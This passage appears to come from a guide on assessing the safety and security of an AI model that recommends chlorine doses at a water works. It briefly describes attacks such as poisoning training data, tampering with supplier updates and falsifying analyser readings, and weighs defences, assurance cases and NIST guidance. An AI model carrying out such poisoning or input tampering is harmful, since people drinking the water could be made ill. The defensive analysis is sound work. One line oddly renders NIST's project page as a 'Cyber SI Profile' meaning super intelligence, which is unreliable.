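| Get in | Compromise the AI supply chain | The attacker alters an update before the supplier sends it |
| Influence the model | Poison its training data | Someone edits stored readings so that the retrained model sets low doses after rain |
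| Cause harm | Feed it misleading inputs | A false analyser reading makes the water look well chlorinated |

ATLAS gives no probabilities for its techniques. It also concentrates on AI, while MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for industrial control systems covers attacks on equipment such as pump controllers. A team that used only ATLAS could protect the model but overlook a pump controller that still has its factory password.

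### How often an unsafe dose gets through

The model makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, which is 10 a year. The checking program misses one in 100 of these errors, so on average an unsafe dose gets past it once every ten years (10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.1 a year). The estimate assumes the operators catch none, because the company hasn't measured how many bad recommendations they catch.

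This multiplication works only if the check doesn't tend to fail when the model does. If both use the same analyser, an attacker who makes the analyser read too high can make both fail, just as the stuck gauge did to the model and the pressure limit at the pumping station. One successful attack every ten years, causing one unsafe dose, adds 0.1 unsafe doses a year and brings the total to 0.2. An attacker who went unnoticed for a day could cause 27 unsafe doses.

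Accidents can also cause the model and the check to fail together. If one of the model's ten dangerous errors each year came from deposits on the shared analyser, the check would miss that one and 1% of the other nine. The expected number of unsafe doses would then be 1.09 a year, about 11 times the original estimate.

Suppose the board has set a limit of 0.15 unsafe doses a year. Safety reviewers who counted only faults would estimate 0.1 a year, and security reviewers who counted only attacks would also estimate 0.1. Both teams would find the system acceptable, although the combined rate of 0.2 exceeds the limit.

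### Why attack rates are harder to estimate

The company can measure fault rates by testing. If it runs the model on 10,000 past sets of readings and finds 10 dangerous errors, the true rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000. If the check misses 10 of 1,000 dangerous doses that testers feed it, its true miss rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Even if both rates were at the top of their ranges, about 0.34 unsafe doses a year would get past the check.

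One attack in ten years is much weaker evidence. By the same calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from once in 400 years to more than once every two years. That range assumes a steady rate of attacks, but attackers choose their targets and change their methods when a defence works, and a newly published flaw can expose hundreds of waterworks on the same day.

The count of past attacks may also be too low. Menon and Vidalis point out that a security breach can continue undetected, while people can usually see an accident immediately.

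The company should therefore show its board the two parts separately instead of a single figure of 0.2. For attacks, it can label the rate as a guess and describe what access an attacker would need, how long the attack could go unnoticed and how many people could drink the water. The board can often choose a control without agreeing on the attack rate.

### Controls and tests

| Control | Effect on accidents | Effect on attacks |
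|---|---|---|
| A second analyser of a different type, on its own cable, which only the check uses | Deposits are unlikely to affect both analysers in the same way | The attacker has to falsify two readings |
| A pump too small to deliver a harmful dose | Prevents dangerously high doses but not low ones | The same |
| More storms in the training data | Fewer errors in dirty water | Little |
| A digital signature on every update | Little | Staff can detect an altered update, unless the attacker controls the supplier's signing system |

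If the second analyser reduced successful attacks from one every 10 years to one every 40, the total would fall from 0.2 to 0.125 unsafe doses a year, which is within the board's limit. That reduction is another guess, but the analyser could be worth buying for the deposits alone.

Researchers have paid little attention to controls that help with both safety and security. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, reports that most work has focused on how the two harm or conflict with each other. Researchers have also studied the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse.

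The company can have security testers and engineers run some tests together. For example, a tester can falsify one analyser's reading on a copy of the system that isn't connected to the water supply, while an engineer watches the recommended dose. They learn how hard the reading is to change and whether the check blocks the resulting dose.

### The assurance case

An assurance case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Here the main claim is that the model is acceptably safe and secure for recommending chlorine doses for river water at this works. It depends on smaller claims that people can check.

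| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely recommends a dangerous dose | 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 past cases | The cases cover three years of the works' own water | A new water source |
| The check catches most of those errors | It missed 10 of 1,000 dangerous doses | It uses different rules and its own analyser | Both analysers share a power supply |
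| Few attackers could falsify both analysers | Testers failed to do so in five days | The testers had the same access as a contractor | One contractor now maintains both |
| Staff can set doses without the AI | A two-night drill | The normal night shift did the work | Staff cuts |

The argument is the easiest part to neglect. Ten misses in 1,000 is good evidence about the check only if the test doses resemble the model's real errors. If testers used doses ten times too high, those would have been easier for the check to catch than a dose slightly too low for dirty water.

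The people who write the case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour. The company could ask someone outside the project to fill in the last column. Security evidence becomes outdated faster than safety evidence. Five days of failed attempts are weaker evidence once attackers have a tool that didn't exist during the test.

### When safety and security conflict

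Torkildson and colleagues use a classification in which safety and security can depend on each other, reinforce each other, conflict or have no effect on each other. Conflicts are hardest to settle during an emergency, when the safety and security teams can each make a good case for their own priority. The treatment works therefore needs a single scale for rating harm, whatever the cause, and one person with the authority to settle conflicts between the teams.

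| Level | Water quality | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose outside the normal range, but the water is safe | Low pressure for up to an hour |
| 2 | One district has to boil its water | One district has no water for up to six hours |
| 3 | People fall ill or suffer injuries | The town or its hospital has no water |

The operations manager on duty is the decision-maker and has a named deputy. Only the manager can stop the water, but the security lead can disconnect the AI without asking, because staff can still set doses by hand.

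*Shutting down or keeping water flowing.* One night the analyser's readings look as if someone has tampered with them. The security lead wants to shut down the whole works. The storage tank holds eight hours' supply, so a long shutdown would leave the town without water, which is level 3. The manager disconnects the AI, stops treatment for an hour while staff test the water with handheld kits, and restarts at a fixed dose if the water is safe. If the tank held only 30 minutes' supply, the manager might have to keep the works running during the tests.

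*Patching or retesting.* The supplier releases a fix for a flaw that lets outsiders take over the model's server, but the company needs two weeks to retest the model after any change. Attackers may exploit a new flaw within hours, so waiting is dangerous, but using the patched model before retesting could change the doses. The manager can have the fix installed immediately and keep the AI off until testing is complete. This takes staff time and perhaps some extra chlorine, but should cause no more than a level 1 event if the operators have kept up their skills.

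The system locks an account after five wrong passwords, which slows down anyone guessing them. The lock could also keep out a tired operator who needs to change the dose, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately. The works can keep the lock for remote connections and provide an emergency account that operators can use only at the control-room panel. Using that account sounds an alarm and leaves a record. Someone who breaks into the control room could misuse it, so the company also has to protect the building.

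Even with a shared scale, the teams may disagree about how much protection is enough. Menon and Vidalis contrast safety's ALARP principle, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", with cybersecurity rules that require measures to be "appropriate and proportionate". Within the law, an organisation bases its security decisions on how much risk it is willing to accept. A security team could therefore accept a risk from an attack that the safety team would have to reduce further if it came from a fault. Where people could be harmed, the company could apply the ALARP test to both attacks and faults, since the person who drinks the water suffers the same harm from either.

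### What studies of joint analysis found

Researchers have proposed many ways to analyse safety and security together. Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, found seven methods and separated those that assess safety and security risks one after the other from those that don't. Lisova, Sljivo and Causevic, in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, reviewed 33 publications on the early stages of system development and called the field "still a developing domain".

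Torkildson and colleagues tried three methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of a cargo ship: FMVEA, STPA with STPA-Sec, and CHASSIS. In FMVEA, analysts go through the components one by one and consider how each could fail and how someone could misuse it. In CHASSIS, they start with the ways people use the system and consider how each could go wrong.

FMVEA took 55 hours and STPA with STPA-Sec took 82, including 30 to draw the control structure. Those totals exclude time spent on countermeasures, but the 82.5 hours for CHASSIS include some of it. The researchers judged the slower methods better at finding hazards. FMVEA mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found dangerous interactions, such as sending the ship to a dock that had withheld permission because other ships were leaving. CHASSIS found problems in the order of operations, but its results depended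 more on who did the analysis.

The study doesn't report the total number of hazards each method found. The researchers used the methods in a fixed order, starting with FMVEA, so they probably knew the boat better when they reached the other two. They concluded that none of the three would be enough for a system that learns, which would need continuous verification. The water works therefore needs to revisit its STPA diagram when it retrains the model.

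*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), a second study of the same boat, added five kinds of threat modelling to STPA-Sec. A data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters, moves and is stored, revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption. Misuse cases revealed two more, attack trees one, a business-process diagram one, and a diagram of social relationships none.

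They also concluded, on weaker evidence, that analysts find more safety risks if they examine security first. In the security-first analysis, the team identified four more communication links that needed protection, but the study gives no count of the additional unsafe commands this revealed. The team was also analysing the boat for the second time and might have noticed more in any order.

Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, avoided that problem by having two independent teams analyse the same conceptual autonomous ship, each using a different method. But with only one team per method, differences in the results could come from the teams instead of the methods. The researchers recommended combining the two methods.

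All three studies compared joint methods, or versions of one joint method, with each other rather than with separate safety and security reviews. The water company therefore can't use these studies to determine whether one process would prevent more harm than two.

### One process or separate reviews

The shared analyser is a good reason to use a single process. The safety team knows that the check depends on the analyser, and the security team knows that an attacker could falsify its readings, but only someone who combines the two facts will find the 0.1 a year from attacks. With a single process, the company also avoids describing the system twice and choosing controls that work against each other.

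In 1999, Eames and Moffett warned against merging safety and security, according to Torkildson and colleagues. They argued that merging them could prevent a thorough analysis of either and hide the conflicts it was supposed to resolve. For example, a joint team led by a security specialist might spend four days on network attacks and an afternoon on storms. Two independent reviews also give the company a second chance to catch a mistake. If a joint team leaves the analyser out of its diagram, everyone who relies on that diagram will probably miss it too.

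The nuclear industry has kept its safety and security experts in separate groups while having them work together where their subjects overlap. IAEA's *New Publication* describes the first joint report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's two expert groups.

The water company could also have its safety and security teams share the analysis but sign off separately. The teams would build the control diagram, the list of harms and the severity scale together. The safety engineer and the security lead would then each write a judgement before seeing the other's. The operations director would normally need both signatures to approve the model. If either person refused to sign, the director could go ahead only with the board's agreement and a written reason.

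This arrangement costs more than a single review and may take longer. A small company with one engineer for both safety and security would have to hire an outside reviewer for the second signature. But the arrangement would reveal the problem with the shared analyser without requiring either specialist to give in to the other, so it seems the best choice for a system that can make people ill.

Each team could instead do its own analysis and exchange the results before approval. The teams would be less likely to share a blind spot, but they would have to reconcile two diagrams, perhaps late in the project, when a second analyser is expensive to add.

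### Where the NIST documents fit

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile can help the company find attacks, choose security controls and plan its monitoring. It groups its advice under the six functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Cyber AI Profile assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. It covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't address whether a genuine recommendation calls for too little chlorine.

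NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. Participants at a workshop that month brought up the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms and practical use cases (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft.

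The April 2026 concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), is closer to what the water works needs. It proposes guidance that would cover attacks, testing, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses some functions but keeps working safely. One of its examples is a plant monitoring system that withstands hostile inputs and whose operators watch for conditions outside its tested range. At the water works, the chlorine model would have to resist a false reading, and its operators would have to notice a storm.

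The concept note is a two-page plan for a profile and contains no limits or test methods that an operator could apply. NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft of the profile. For now, the company can use the note as a list of topics to cover when it defines the model's limits and chooses tests.

NIST is also considering whether to treat attacks and malfunctions separately when it updates its incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Two parts would suit specialists, but the treatment works needs a single first response to any false reading, such as disconnecting the AI and testing the water by hand.

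### Changes that reopen approval

After approval, the company monitors the model for drift, counts the dangerous doses the check blocks, and watches for unexpected access. The assurance case predicts about 10 blocked doses a year. If the model still worked as well as it did in the tests, 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 300, so the company could reopen approval if the count reaches 20. A fall to zero also deserves attention, because the check may have stopped working.

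Some changes need a new approval even if the monitoring looks normal.

| Change | Why the old approval may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the model | The measured error rate belongs to the old version | Accuracy tests, then the search for causes |
| The works adds a water source | The new water may be outside the model's tested range | Limits and accuracy tests |
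| Someone replaces or moves an analyser, or connects it to another network | The model and the check may no longer be independent | STPA, threat model and attack tests |
| The model begins to control the pump directly | The operator no longer has to accept each dose | The whole process |
| The company cuts the night shift | Too few staff may be left to set doses by hand | The drill without AI |
| Researchers publish a new attack on this kind of model | The earlier attack tests didn't include it | Threat model and attack tests |
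| An unsafe dose or an intruder gets past a control | At least one claim in the case may be wrong | That claim and everything that depends on it |

The company should decide in advance which changes don't reopen approval, such as a new password or an identical replacement cable. If every small repair reopened it, staff would have a reason not to report repairs. An annual review can catch small changes that matter when combined, such as three new network connections in a year.

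For each trigger, the company also has to decide whether to keep the model running during the review. If the trigger is a new attack technique, the company could leave the model on if the second analyser still protects against a false reading. If an unsafe dose has reached the water, the operations manager should switch the model off until the safety engineer and the security lead have both signed again.
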